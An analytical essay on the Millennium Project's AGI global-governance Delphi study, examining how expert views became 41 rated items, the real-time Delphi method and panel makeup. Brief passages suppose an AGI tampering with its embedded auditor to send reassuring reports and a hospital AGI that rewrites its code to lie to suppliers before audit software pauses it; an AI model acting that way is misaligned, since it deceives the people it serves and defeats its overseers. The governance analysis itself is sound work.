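Domingos made a stronger argument in answer to another question. A law is a fixed set of rules, he said, and any fixed rule for AI will forbid some things it should allow, or allow some it should forbid, and probably both. Russell's solution was a regulator with technical expertise and the power to make and change its own rules without waiting for a new law. Domingos wanted governments to use AI to regulate AI. A "battery of AIs" would deal with the companies' AIs and consult human officials when something new came up. So he wasn't against all oversight, and his idea is fairly close to the governance model that Phase 2 participants later rated highest.

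The Russian respondent objected that whoever leads the AI race could design global rules that quietly preserve that lead. Suppose a treaty requires every new AGI to pass two years of tests in an approved laboratory, and all the approved laboratories are in the United States. The rule is the same for everyone, but it only delays an American company, while it may stop a Russian or Brazilian one altogether.

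This objection applies especially to anything modelled on nuclear treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. The OECD specialist recommended non-proliferation as a basis for agreement, arguing that the United States and China might both want to keep advanced AI away from less reliable countries. The specialist suggested that the AI powers share the benefits or offer compensation to make this acceptable. The Russian respondent presumably feared this kind of arrangement.

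Others feared that companies would shape the rules in their own favor. Goertzel expected large corporations to capture heavy regulation and use it to shut out competitors. Erwu Liu of Tongji University in Shanghai warned that powerful groups might skew the rules towards their own short-term interests, though he also thought too little regulation was dangerous. These are good reasons to examine who writes the rules and who can afford to comply, but they don't show that having no rules would be better, since the leading companies and countries would keep their advantage then too.

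### The press release of August 2023

The Millennium Project's press release of 22 August 2023 includes very little of this disagreement. It presents the report as a warning, with a list of "key findings" and a call from Glenn for a UN convention and a UN AGI Agency. It describes limits on research as controversial and distrust between countries as an enormous obstacle, but leaves out that some of the 55 thought a treaty impossible or regulation harmful.

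One of the report's findings is that enforcement may require "military capabilities", though only one participant, an anonymous OECD specialist, had argued for that in any detail. The release includes Goertzel's remark that control of AGI matters more than a list of ethics, but gives little hint that he expected the kind of treaty Glenn was calling for to fail.

The press release also changed some of the quotations. In the report, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI says that "next token prediction could surpass human intelligence". Next-token prediction is the method behind chatbots, which learn to guess the next piece of a text. In the press release, the quotation becomes "the next advance could surpass human intelligence", which turns a claim about how far one method could go into a claim that superhuman AI might be one step away. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had said that everyone was in the same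 boat, that we'd all be doomed if things went badly, and that everyone should share the benefits if they went well, but the release leaves out the part about benefits.

The release also attributes to Sutskever a sentence calling alignment with human values "critical but challenging". Two weeks later, in an article for the online magazine Mindplex, Amara Angelica, a member of the Millennium Project's AGI team, attributed the same sentence to Goertzel. Goertzel probably did not say it, because in Phase 1 he claimed that alignment had already been achieved in theory and that the real problem was the people who run governments and companies.

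In Finland, Sirkka Heinonen and Paula Pättikangas read the same report very differently. They presented the Millennium Project's findings in September 2023, and one of their slides gives the view of "many of the respondents" as "AGI development itself should not be regulated". On this reading, governments should control who uses AGI and for what. People in the audience found this interesting or alarming, and some wondered whether respondents from the Global South or the Nordic countries would have answered differently.

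Phase 1 doesn't show which summary is more accurate, because the project didn't tally the responses. Heinonen and Pättikangas said they put some emphasis on the most frequent responses, which favours people who answered many questions. Goertzel and Kelley, who answered far more than most, were hostile to government regulation of AI. Their opinions recur from Question 1 to Question 22, while Bengio, who wanted strict international rules, appears only three times.

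In August 2026 the Millennium Project (2026) republished the material in a 169-page report and described all of it as coming from "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", although about 30 of them had never been interviewed. The project still prefers to emphasize the warning. Its press release quotes only one of the 55, Russell, who says that creating AGI before solving the problems of governing it would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization".

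## How the answers became 41 items and five models

A large panel can't rate free-form answers on a scale, so the project had to turn the Phase 1 material into specific proposals. About half of the 41 items have a recognisable predecessor in the paper Glenn wrote for the European Commission, so the Millennium Project is only partly right in saying that its team used the experts' views to create Phase 2. The Commission's edition of Glenn's paper is dated February 2023, six months before the Phase 1 report came out.

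The paper lists 18 possible "initial conditions" for AGI, which Glenn offered as a starting point for discussion. At least twelve of them reappear in the questionnaire. The table gives ten items in shortened form, with the earliest source of each.

| Phase 2 item | Earliest source | How the earlier version differed |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable its human-controlled off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | Glenn | It covered only the AGI's own off-switch. Glenn thought that blocking human intervention might sometimes be desirable. |
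| Users keep a log, like a flight recorder | Glenn | The AGI kept the log. |
| No subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | Glenn | It banned only subliminal techniques, and only for "nefarious purposes". |
| Continuous audit through software embedded in the AGI | Glenn | The software was connected to the AGI. |
| Ability to distinguish "how we act vs. how we should act" | Glenn | No difference |
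| Self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision | Glenn | It covered only self-replication. |
| Built-in audit software pauses the AGI after an unexpected action and finds the cause | Glenn for the idea, ChatGPT in Phase 1 for the wording | Glenn listed the analysis and the pause separately. |
| Criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it must ask a human | ChatGPT in Phase 1 | Almost no difference |
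| Learn from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | Beridze in Phase 1 | He added that all three had major drawbacks as models for AI. |
| "Rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | Goertzel in Phase 1 | He was describing how to build an AGI, not proposing a rule. |

A shared phrase shows where an idea first appeared, but not who persuaded the team to include it. Some of Glenn's safeguards also had support in Phase 1. The respondent at the Russian Academy of Sciences named a "red button" as a top priority, and Russell wanted AI systems that would always let people switch them off. But the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report quotes nobody on flight recorders or subliminal techniques, so the team presumably took those two questionnaire items directly from Glenn's paper.

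### ChatGPT, Asimov and other sources

Glenn wanted guard rails that would trigger an analysis whenever an AGI did something unanticipated. ChatGPT's answer to Question 19 described an audit system that would pause the AGI and "determine why and how the AGI failed or caused harm". The Phase 2 item uses the same words, except that it replaces "the AGI" with "it". ChatGPT's answer also repeated Glenn's pause command, so the chatbot probably supplied only the wording for his idea.

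The item about when an AGI should check with a human is stranger, because it isn't in Glenn's paper and no human respondent proposed such criteria. Russell came closest when he said that an AI unsure of what people want would ask permission before doing anything potentially harmful. Unless the criteria were already in the prompt, participants rated a rule that a chatbot had proposed, without being told so in the questionnaire. The rule may still be a good one, but it doesn't fit the project's statement that it built Phase 2 on "expert views".

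Other items do come from the experts. Yudong Yang of Alibaba wrote about audits to ensure that AI systems "align with societal values and priorities", and an item on national licensing repeats the phrase. Gabriel Mukobi's proposal to track AI chips probably led to the item on intercepting chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders. That item also covers the offenders' electricity, perhaps because Dale Moore, a consultant to the US Defense Department, mentioned access to power as a constraint on bad actors.

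One item requires an AGI to respect the three laws of robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. Paul Werbos, a member of the study team, was the only Phase 1 respondent who mentioned them, and he said they did not reflect the technology now arriving. A Phase 2 participant also objected that Asimov had used the laws as a plot device and repeatedly shown how they fail.

A few items have no obvious source in either document, including the rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI and never as a person. The team had also read articles and conference papers, and its members no doubt had ideas of their own, so an item's presence on the list is not evidence that any of the 55 supported it.

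### Small changes with large effects

Glenn wanted the flight recorder to log changes to the AGI's neural network, but not all of its activity. He also wanted the system to store enough data to reconstruct a decision after an error, and developers to keep detailed records of their design work. In the Millennium Project's slides for its November 2023 meeting in Dubai, both developers and users keep a log, but in the questionnaire only users do.

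One participant objected that making users keep a log was "an open door for privacy violations", and another asked what user was going to keep such a log. The privacy objection is a good one against the new version, but it is much weaker against a record of how the machine changed. The item's low rating may therefore be little evidence of how the panel would have rated Glenn's original proposal, which it never saw.

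The change to the continuous audit is smaller but may matter more. Glenn wanted the auditing software connected to the AGI, but the Phase 2 item describes software inside it. An AGI that can edit its own code might also edit the auditor and keep sending reassuring reports. Separate software would probably be harder to tamper with.

### Missing proposals

None of the 41 items is a pause or a ban. Yudkowsky had wanted development to stop, Tegmark and Tallinn had called for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, and the retired OECD specialist had wanted a way to enforce a global pause. A Phase 2 participant who agreed with them could say so only in a comment.

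The list also leaves out Russell's proposed chips that won't run uncertified code and Tallinn's proposed limit on computing operations, although both are concrete enough to rate. Interpol doesn't appear in the questionnaire, even though Glenn's own paper proposed giving it the power to freeze an AGI that had failed an audit or had no licence, and an anonymous respondent at a Chinese institute also wanted it to enforce the rules.

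All six questions about rules are limited to nonmilitary AGI. This limit may have made the subject more manageable, but Yang had wanted an international agency specifically for AGI in weapons, and Hinton had worried about autonomous soldiers. The limit also conflicts with an item that would have the UN agency deter AGI arms races. One participant pointed out this contradiction, and another asked how a civilian agency would control military AGI.

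### From seven models to five

Glenn's paper also contains seven possible models of global governance, each with a short verdict.

| Glenn's model | His verdict | What happened in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency with enforcement powers, like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Easiest to understand, but probably too static | Not a separate option |
| A body like the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, alongside treaties | Has not led to governance of climate change | Became one of the 41 items, as a monitoring system |
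| An online collective-intelligence system that governs through information | Useful for choosing an AGI, but unproven as a way to govern one | Left out |
| Coordinating committees, backed by national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Too many ways to avoid the standards | Left out |
| Standards from the UN or from technical bodies, used for audits and licences | Would influence buyers, but needs every country to ratify | Survives only in items on licensing |
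| Separate functions for existing bodies, such as the WTO and the UN agencies for telecommunications and intellectual property | Likely to happen in part, but insufficient | Kept, with a new UN AGI Agency in charge |
| A decentralised, semi-autonomous TransInstitution | "Could be the most effective", but the most difficult to establish | Kept, with a set of narrow AI systems added |

The Millennium Project uses the term "TransInstitution" for a body that governments, companies, universities, NGOs and international organisations run jointly. In the Phase 1 report, the project reprinted the seven models, with Glenn's verdicts, below the interview questions. If respondents received that page, they knew which model he preferred before they answered the question about models. The Phase 2 questions, as published, contain no verdicts.

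The narrow AI systems in the Phase 2 model resemble the AI regulators that Pedro Domingos had proposed. In one scenario in Glenn's paper, a UN agency instead uses an AGI to help govern other AGIs, because only an AGI can keep up with them. Glenn may have changed his mind, or the team may have thought an AGI too dangerous for the job. But if the scenario is right, the narrow systems could not keep up.

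The other three models are not on Glenn's list. One would divide a UN AI agency into a narrow-AI division and an AGI division. That fits Glenn's insistence that AGI needs its own rules, but it is a plan for organising an agency and could be combined with the multi-agency model. Because some of the models can be combined, a participant could sensibly have rated several of them high.

Another model would put the most powerful AI chips into a few internationally supervised computing centres. The Dubai slides attribute this model to Yudkowsky, but he doesn't mention it in any of his answers in the Phase 1 report. The nearest proposal there is Bengio's, for several highly secure laboratories under multinational oversight. Every treaty member would be guaranteed equal access to the chips, but the survey question doesn't specify what the supervisors would allow anyone to do with them. A high rating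 could therefore have come from someone who wanted to stop AGI or from someone who wanted to share it.

### The network and the nuclear agency

The last model is the "decentralized emergence" of an AGI that nobody owns, through the work of many developers "like SingularityNet". Goertzel, the company's chief executive, had argued for this approach in Phase 1, and Glenn had already described SingularityNET in his paper as a place where AGI might emerge from many interactions. But Glenn treats decentralisation as a way of developing AGI, not of governing it. His worst scenario, in which a superintelligence emerges without anyone noticing, includes AGIs from such networks.

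There is no evidence that Amara Angelica, the SingularityNET editor on the study team, asked for the model, and Goertzel's answers are enough to explain why it was included. The question should still have left out the company's name, because participants who had heard of SingularityNET were rating the company as well as the idea. Glenn had named several similar platforms, including Cortex and Fetch.ai, but only SingularityNET appears in the questionnaire.

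The meaning of "effective" is also unclear here. A participant might think such a network would be very effective at producing AGI but hopeless at controlling it. The question also compares the network to the Internet, "like no one owns the Internet". One participant replied that this was untrue and that such oversimplifications were dangerous.

The most surprising omission from the five models that participants rated is an agency like the IAEA. Marcus, Yang, Russell and Hogenhout all discussed one in Phase 1, which was more support than any of the five models received there. It was still first on the list of example models in the Dubai slides, ten days after the survey opened. The multi-agency model is the closest, since it also has a UN agency at the centre. But the question doesn't mention inspections or enforcement, and the model assigns some of the work to the WTO and the UN's development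 programme. A supporter of a nuclear-style agency might have rated it lower for either reason.

### A UN agency taken for granted

Four of the six questions about rules ask what a UN AGI Agency should include or require when it certifies national licensing systems. They contain 28 of the 41 items. The other 13 are rules for a "governance system", which could be national or international. Only the later questions about models let participants rate how well a UN agency would work.

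Beridze said in Phase 1 that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet talking about a UN convention or a UN agency for AGI. A few months later, a UN agency was the premise of most of the survey. Neither Glenn's paper nor the Phase 1 answers include the arrangement in which countries license AGIs and the UN certifies the licensing procedures.

The premise makes low ratings difficult to interpret. On the item about unscheduled inspections, one person may think inspections essential but want national regulators to order them, without any UN agency. Another may support the agency but think that inspectors would find nothing. If both rate the item 4, they appear to agree. In a comment about access to an AGI's code, one participant did separate the measure from the question of who should carry it out, suggesting that national agencies should have the access and report to the UN. Another found the proposals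 interesting but "based on very strong institutional thinking".

The invitations had a similar slant. In *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi*, Di Berardo (2023) asked people to judge the elements "necessary" for safe and productive global governance. *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described them as the kind of items that national legislation and UN governance would have to consider. Someone who doubted that global governance was possible might reasonably have concluded that the survey was not meant for them.

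### Two proposals, one mark

Glenn's condition on self-replication became "recursive self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. A participant suggested separating the two, which seems right, since one may want an AGI to improve its code but never to copy itself. It is also unclear whether the item permits these abilities or restricts them. Someone who wants AGI to improve quickly and someone who wants a human to approve every step could both give it a 9.

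Several other items have the same fault. One is to audit training material both to avoid biases and to instil shared human values, but these aims could conflict if a shared value is itself a prejudice. The off-switch rule combines three prohibitions and overlaps with another item, under which an AGI cannot turn its own power switch on or off. Two further items require automatic shutdown when an AGI breaks the rules. But if the shutdown software is part of the AGI, the AGI is turning itself off, which the power-switch item forbids.

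Some items are so vague that it is unclear what they would require. Developers would have to prove "safety" before the UN certified a licence, but a participant called the word too vague and proposed starting with a few red lines, such as self-replication and advice to terrorists on bioweapons. Another participant said there was no time to define the "most powerful" chips. Taken literally, the rule against modifying historical data might stop an AGI from correcting a misspelt name in an archive.

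Other items are goals that hardly anyone would oppose, such as making the agency agile enough to anticipate changes in AGI. A high mark for agility doesn't help anyone design an agile agency. Few of the 41 items meet the better standard Glenn had set in his paper, where he wrote that the next step was to define the conditions precisely enough for a third party to audit them.

### Room to object

The project still needed specific proposals. If it had asked only whether AGI should be safe, everyone would have said yes. A specific item gives people something to disagree with, and participants made many of the criticisms above. Gordon's model policy Delphi works the same way, and the staff of any such study have to choose and rephrase answers.

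Participants could also skip any question, comment on every group of items and describe their own model of governance in Question 12. Some used that question to bring back ideas the team had left out, including controls like those on nuclear weapons and certification by an international standards body. The last group of rules had an entry called "Others", which 31% of raters scored 9 or 10, though the published results don't show what they were rating.

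Gordon and Helmer could reword their questions between rounds. A Real-Time Delphi has no later round, so the project could not use objections to improve the items while people were rating them. It fixed some items afterwards, in its recommendations. It separated self-replication from self-improvement, allowed an AGI to use its power switch under "some predetermined procedure", and exempted psychological techniques that people agree to, as in a weight-loss programme. These versions are better, but the panel never rated them.

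## How the Real-Time Delphi ran and who took part

Gordon had helped invent the roundless format, which gave the project no chance to reword its items. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave Articulate Software, a small San Francisco company, a grant to find a faster way to collect judgements in tactical situations. The company's chief executive, Adam Pease, developed the method with Gordon, and they published it in 2006. Their paper, *RT Delphi*, illustrated it with a Millennium Project exercise on how to prioritise strategies against terrorism by a single deranged individual.

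### What a participant sees

A participant logs in to a website and finds a questionnaire. Next to each numerical question, the screen shows the group's median so far, the middle half of the answers and the number of people who have replied. A button opens a window with the reasons others have given. The participant enters a rating and, if she likes, a reason. If her rating is far from the group's, the software flags it and prompts her to explain. When she saves her answers, the software updates the group's figures for the next person who opens the page.

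A Real-Time Delphi uses a single questionnaire. A participant who comes back to it "in a minute or a day", as Gordon put it in his handbook chapter, finds her earlier answers filled in. If other people have answered since, the median may have moved and there may be new arguments to read. She can change her rating, add a reason or leave everything as it was. The study ends when the organisers close the site. Gordon and Pease thought a small group with laptops in a conference room might finish in 20 minutes, while a worldwide panel could take weeks.

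Later versions differ in when people first see the group's answers. The version described in *Real-Time Delphi*, from the German research institute IZT, lets everyone read the other participants' assessments from the start. Steiner (2026) helped develop the software described in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, which can hide the assessments from participants until they have answered or until a set number of people have finished.

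It is less clear what the AGI panel saw. The Millennium Project's page about the method says that returning participants see their own answers next to the group's "evolving perspective". But Di Berardo's invitation to the AGI study mentions only that people can read others' views and edit their own comments, and the introduction to the Phase 2 report describes the process similarly. If participants saw comments but no medians, they could read each other's reasons but could not tell how many people shared them.

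### Does dropping the rounds change the answers?

The early evidence came from the method's inventor, Gordon, who described a Millennium Project study of future energy developments in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (2007). Gordon judged the information comparable to what a conventional Delphi would have taken longer to produce.

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, compared real-time studies with conventional ones. They examined whether people respond differently to feedback, whether they converge more or less when they answer repeatedly, and whether those who join early behave differently from those who join late. They found no significant differences between the two formats.

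It was not a very strong test, however. Quirke, Healy and colleagues (2021) noted in *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set* that the participants came from different countries, answered at different times and had not been randomly assigned to a format. Any of these could have hidden an effect of the format.

A later randomised trial did much better. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 222 parents, healthcare providers and researchers to a real-time Delphi or one with three rounds. To help decide what every trial of a treatment for neonatal encephalopathy (a disorder of brain function in newborn babies) should measure, participants rated the importance of outcomes such as seizures and survival from 1 to 9. This task is closer to the AGI study than Dalkey's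 questions about African telephones, because nobody can look up how important an outcome is.

In the real-time version, participants rated an outcome before seeing anyone else's answers. The page then showed how parents, healthcare providers and researchers had each rated it, and participants could change their rating immediately or come back later. In the other version, they had to wait for the next round.

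| | Real-time | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 111 | 111 |
| People who completed the survey | 92 (83%) | 60 (54%) |
| Time the survey was open | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Outcomes accepted, out of 92 | 65 | 50 |
| Outcomes rejected | 6 | 12 |

An outcome qualified if at least 70% of all participants rated it 7 or more and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or less, or if more than 70% of the parents rated it 7 or more. The two groups reached the same verdict on 67 of the 92 outcomes. On the other 25 (26 in the trial's abstract), exactly one group was undecided, so neither group rejected an outcome that the other accepted.

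But the real-time group gave more favourable ratings in 23 of the 25 cases. The reason is unclear from the trial, and it may be chance, since a few generous raters can raise the ratings for many outcomes at once. Still, a percentage from a real-time study may not match what the same people would have produced in rounds.

Participants in the trial also rarely revised their ratings. Among the first 17 recruits to the real-time survey, 93% of ratings never changed, and among later recruits 86% never changed. The ratings of people who did revise moved much closer together. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 2.07 to 1.68, compared with a fall from 1.92 to 1.87 for all participants. Quirke and colleagues concluded that most participants were satisfied with their first ratings. That's plausible, although some may not have wanted to reconsider 92 outcomes.

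### The influence of early answers

Everyone in a Delphi with rounds sees the same summary, but Steiner points out that what people see in a real-time Delphi depends on when they take part. Suppose the first five people to rate a rule on surprise inspections give it 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A sixth would have given it a 9, but she sees a median of 5 and gives it a 7. If she had arrived first, she would have given it the 9, and the other five would have seen that rating. Her change from 9 to 7 also lowers the share of top ratings.

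*BARD* (2020), which presents a method for groups to analyse evidence together, lists anchoring on the earliest responses among the well-known problems of group work. In its version of the Real-Time Delphi, people answer individually before they see anyone else's response. In *Anchoring as a structural bias of deliberation*, Braun, Rafiee Rad and Roy found in a computer model that early speakers can have more influence on a group even when everyone in it is fully rational, though they modelled people deliberating rather than filling in a questionnaire.

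The medical trial tried to address this by having 17 people from all three groups answer first, so that the next participant would see a reasonably balanced set of ratings. Among people who changed a rating, later recruits still moved closer to the group's final average than early ones. According to the trial's estimates, the first recruit closed about 78% of the gap and the last recruit closed all of it.

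This pattern is less alarming than it sounds, because it could appear even if the first and last recruits were equally willing to follow the group. The first was adjusting to an average that later moved, while the last saw one that was almost final.

The introduction to the Phase 2 report doesn't mention any preparation of this kind. The AGI survey was open for 47 days, so someone who answered on the second day and never returned saw far less of the debate than someone who answered on 30 December, when almost all of it had been posted.

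### The invitation

Di Berardo posted the invitation on the project's website on 20 November 2023, five days after the survey opened. The page was public and included the access code, so anyone who found it could enter an email address, answer a few demographic questions and start rating, although the invitation was addressed to people who "have been recommended" because of their experience. The panel therefore probably included self-selected participants as well as people the Nodes had chosen. Nobody can calculate a response rate because the number of people who read the invitation is unknown.

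Participants could skip any question. The invitation describes the first two sets of questions as more technical and the third and fourth as more about international governance, presumably so that a lawyer, for example, would know where to start. In the published report, the first question covers both automatic shutdown and compliance with a UN convention. If the survey had the same order, a lawyer who relied on this description may have skipped a question she was well qualified to answer.

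The project promised not to connect anyone's name with an answer unless the person had signed it. It also promised to send all respondents the results and to list their names, except for those who asked not to be listed. In a signed comment, one participant, Boris Grozdanoff, gave a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years. The project's staff shortened the comments before publishing them in the report.

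The definition of AGI is more of a problem. The invitation defines AGI as an AI that can devise new strategies for new problems at least as well as humans. This leaves out an AI's ability to edit its own code, which was Glenn's main reason for wanting continuous audits.

A participant who relied only on the invitation's definition might have pictured a brilliant chatbot that never changes, and could reasonably have rated continuous audits low and a single inspection before release high. Someone who pictured a program that rewrites itself every night could reasonably have done the opposite. The questionnaire may have given the fuller definition, which would have helped people who read it carefully, but the invitation should not have left out the part on which several of the rules depended.

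### 338, 229 or 335

Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer. The other 109 answered nothing, although the Millennium Project's Phase 2 report gives their number as 113. This small error does not affect the ratings. The report describes these people as "interested parties" and says it was useful that they could read the proposals, which is reasonable as long as they are not counted as raters.

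The Millennium Project's later figure of 335 assessors seems to include people who gave no answers. It is 46% higher than the 229 who responded to anything. Fewer than 229 may have responded to any particular item, because people could skip questions, and the total would include someone who wrote one comment and rated nothing.

The study's figure of 65 countries also refers to the people who signed in. The report names 214 participants, with addresses in 47 countries. The other 15 presumably asked to be left out. Even if each came from a different country not already on the list, the total would be only 62.

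The report doesn't include a more important figure, the number of people who rated each item. It gives a total of 2,109 answers, "both textual and numeric", but doesn't define what counts as one answer. The first question, for example, has seven items, so a person who rated all of them may have been counted as giving one answer or seven.

The 2,109 answers include comments, so if each rating counts as one answer, the 41 items and five models had fewer than 46 raters each on average. If a person's whole response to one of the 12 questions counts as one answer, the average could be as high as 176 people per question. The 70% of raters who gave a 9 or 10 to the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules could therefore be 70% of about 45 people or of well over 150.

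A one-point lead represents less than one person if there were 45 raters, and about two people if there were 170. In either case, a rule with 70% is clearly more popular than one with 30%, but the exact order of rules with similar scores means very little.

The report also doesn't give the initial ratings or the number of participants who returned or changed a rating. Without these figures, nobody can measure whether the panel moved towards agreement. If participants behaved like those in the medical trial, most of the published ratings were their first answers. They may have revised even less, since people in the medical trial saw the group's answers as soon as they had rated an outcome and later received emails asking them to come back. The AGI study may have worked more like an ordinary online survey in which people could read one another's comments.

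### Who was on the panel

Of the people who gave their gender, 76% were men. The regional shares in the next table come from the report's appendix. They fit a total of 306 almost exactly, but not 229 or 338.

| Region | Published share | People, if the total was 306 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 38.56% | 118 |
| North America | 21.56% | 66 |
| Latin America | 18.63% | 57 |
| Asia | 17.32% | 53 |
| Africa | 2.96% | 9 |
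| Other | 0.97% | 3 |

If the figure of 306 is right, the shares probably describe the people who signed in and gave a region, at least 77 of whom answered nothing. The regional balance of the people who gave ratings could be rather different. Africa's already very small share is probably even smaller among them, since only four of the 214 named participants give an African address, in Cairo, Tripoli, Nairobi and Yaoundé.

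Phase 2 filled one of the gaps in Phase 1, which had nobody from a Latin American institution. Participants from Mexico, Brazil, Chile and several neighbouring countries appear throughout the list. But the list names two participants from India and none from Japan, while Bulgaria, with fewer than seven million people, has twelve, all in Sofia. Germany and France together have seven.

This is probably because the Nodes recruited from the people they knew. Gordon warned in his handbook that "daisy chaining", in which experts recommend other experts, can lead to a panel made up of cliques. Five of the named participants work for LKS, a company in the Basque Country, and four for the Finland Futures Research Centre. One of those four, Osmo Kuusi, had already drafted an initiative in favour of a UN agency for AGI.

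The organisers also took part. The participant list includes Glenn, Gordon, Di Berardo (who wrote the invitation), and three people who give the project's Mexican branch as their affiliation. Two other participants work for 4CF, the Warsaw company that makes the survey platform the project now uses.

Organisers can have useful opinions, but six of them could matter quite a lot among only 45 raters, since they would make up 13% of the total if all of them rated an item. Glenn and Gordon had also helped write the questions, so it would have been better if they had commented without rating, or if the project had published the results with and without their ratings.

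The panel had much less expertise in AI research than the 55 people in Phase 1, although at least five of them took part again, including Stuart Russell, Gabriel Mukobi and Yudong Yang. None of the named participants lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta as an employer, and one lists Microsoft. The participant list usually gives an institution, not a field, so the university staff may include more AI researchers than the list shows. It would still be wrong to call the ratings the opinion of AI experts.

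### The case for lawyers, diplomats and futurists

The project wanted a panel that included more than AI experts. Di Berardo's invitation argues that trusted global governance of AGI will also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists, and the Phase 2 report repeats the argument. It is a good argument, because a person who trains neural networks has no special knowledge of whether China would let foreign inspectors into a laboratory, or how long 193 governments would need to ratify a treaty.

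The argument also fits Gordon's view that different questions need different experts. He thought that forecasts might require hands-on research experience, that questions about what ought to happen have a moral and political side, and that policy questions call for "knowledge of the art of the possible". The study's rules and models involve all three kinds of question. For example, lawyers and diplomats are suited to judging whether the UN should certify national licences, and engineers to judging whether software inside an AGI could audit it continuously.

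The panel the project recruited only partly matches the one it described. The named participants include two people who call themselves international lawyers, a former Chilean energy minister and someone from the Icelandic parliament. The later publicity mentions diplomats, but nobody on the list gives a foreign ministry or an embassy as an affiliation, though some of the retired people and consultants may have worked for one. Futurists are much better represented, with more than 20 participants giving a futures or foresight organisation as their affiliation, not counting the Millennium Project itself.

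Organisers can avoid this with a simple table described in Gordon's handbook. It lists the skills they need along the top and possible participants down the side, and they tick what each person can contribute. If the column for treaty law had been almost empty in the AGI study, the Nodes would have known to look next for people with that expertise.

Even a well-balanced panel produces confusing results if the organisers publish only one percentage for everyone. Suppose 30 lawyers and 15 engineers rate the rule on continuous audits. The lawyers like constant supervision, and 20 of them rate the rule 9 or 10. The engineers doubt that the software would work, and only one rates it that highly. The combined share of top ratings is 47%, so readers would see an evenly divided panel and not learn that most of the lawyers want the rule and almost none of the engineers think it is feasible.

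Separate figures for each profession would have shown this. In the medical trial, participants saw the ratings of parents, healthcare providers and researchers separately, and the parents' ratings counted for more in deciding which outcomes to accept. The Millennium Project deliberately brought together people from different fields but reported their ratings as a single number, with no breakdown by profession.

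## What participants recommended on licensing, audits and shutdown

The 41 items contain most of a licensing system, although the Millennium Project spread its parts across six questions. A developer would first prove in an audit that its AGI is safe. A national agency would then license the AGI, using a procedure certified by the UN AGI Agency. After that, software inside the AGI would audit it continuously and could pause it.

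The wording leaves some doubt about what the UN would certify. One item mentions UN certification of "a national license", which would mean examining every AGI in the world. Most of the questionnaire describes certification of licensing procedures, of which there would be no more than about 200. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published ten weeks before the survey opened, proposed a similar arrangement in which an international organisation certifies jurisdictions instead of companies.

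### A hospital AGI in Chile

Suppose a company in Chile builds an AGI to manage medicine supplies for hospitals. The AGI can order drugs, negotiate with suppliers and rewrite its own code. Chile's licensing procedure requires a safety test, continuous auditing and clear liability for harm. The UN AGI Agency has already certified that procedure, so the company deals only with the Chilean agency.

Auditors put the AGI into a simulated hospital network where insulin is running short. One supplier sends false figures, and a manager orders the AGI to stop halfway through a purchase. The auditors also look at the training material, the company's computer security and its staff. The AGI passes, and Chile licenses it.

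The idea of a simulation comes from the slides for the Dubai meeting, in which the Millennium Project (2023) wanted developers to prove an AGI was safe by simulating how well it kept to agreed values. The questionnaire did not mention simulations, so participants had to rate a proof of safety without knowing what would count as one. The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (2024), a briefing sheet, includes the simulations again. It calls for a national licensing system and for NIST, the US standards institute, to prepare the tests.

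Once the AGI is running, the hospitals keep a log of what they ask it to do, and the auditing software reports to the Chilean agency, which is connected to the UN agency. After three months, the AGI rewrites the code it uses to negotiate. It starts falsely telling suppliers that a rival hospital has cancelled its orders. The auditing software detects an action that nobody anticipated, pauses the AGI and starts an evaluation. Investigators can tell from the log whether a user asked for the lie. The Chilean agency can also send inspectors without warning and withdraw the licence.

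Even if the software works, the pause may come during a real insulin shortage. Chile's government may also be reluctant to punish its most successful technology company. The UN agency could then stop certifying Chile's procedure, but that would hurt Chilean companies that had done nothing wrong. None of the 41 items specifies what losing certification would mean. The nearest thing to a penalty is a power to intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders, which 38% of raters gave a 9 or 10.

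### Shutdown, identity and conduct

Participants rated rules for the AGI itself most highly. For 14 of the 18 items on its shutdown, identity and conduct, at least 50% of the ratings were the highest possible.

| Subject | Item, shortened | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch, its own or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| Shutdown | People and automatic systems can turn it off when it breaks operating rules | 70% |
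| Shutdown | Cannot turn its own or another AGI's power switch on or off | 66% |
| Shutdown | Proof that it can shut down automatically if it breaks rules or guardrails | 65% |
| Shutdown | Built-in audit software pauses it after an unexpected action and finds the cause | 55% |
| Identity | Must identify as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Identity | Must specify that an AGI generated its output | 60% |
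| Conduct | No operation or changes by unauthorised persons or machines | 73% |
| Conduct | No subliminal or psychological manipulation | 68% |
| Conduct | No modification of historical data or records | 66% |
| Conduct | Respect for Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
| Conduct | Demonstrated prevention of deepfakes and disinformation | 52% |
| Conduct | Criteria for when it may act alone and when it must ask a human | 52% |
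| Conduct | Reinforces human development instead of treating individuals as commodities | 51% |
| Conduct | Can distinguish how we act from how we should act | 45% |
| Conduct | Output makes clear why it requests an action, and on what assumptions | 41% |
| Conduct | Self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision | 41% |
| Conduct | Self-reflection and compassion | 29% |

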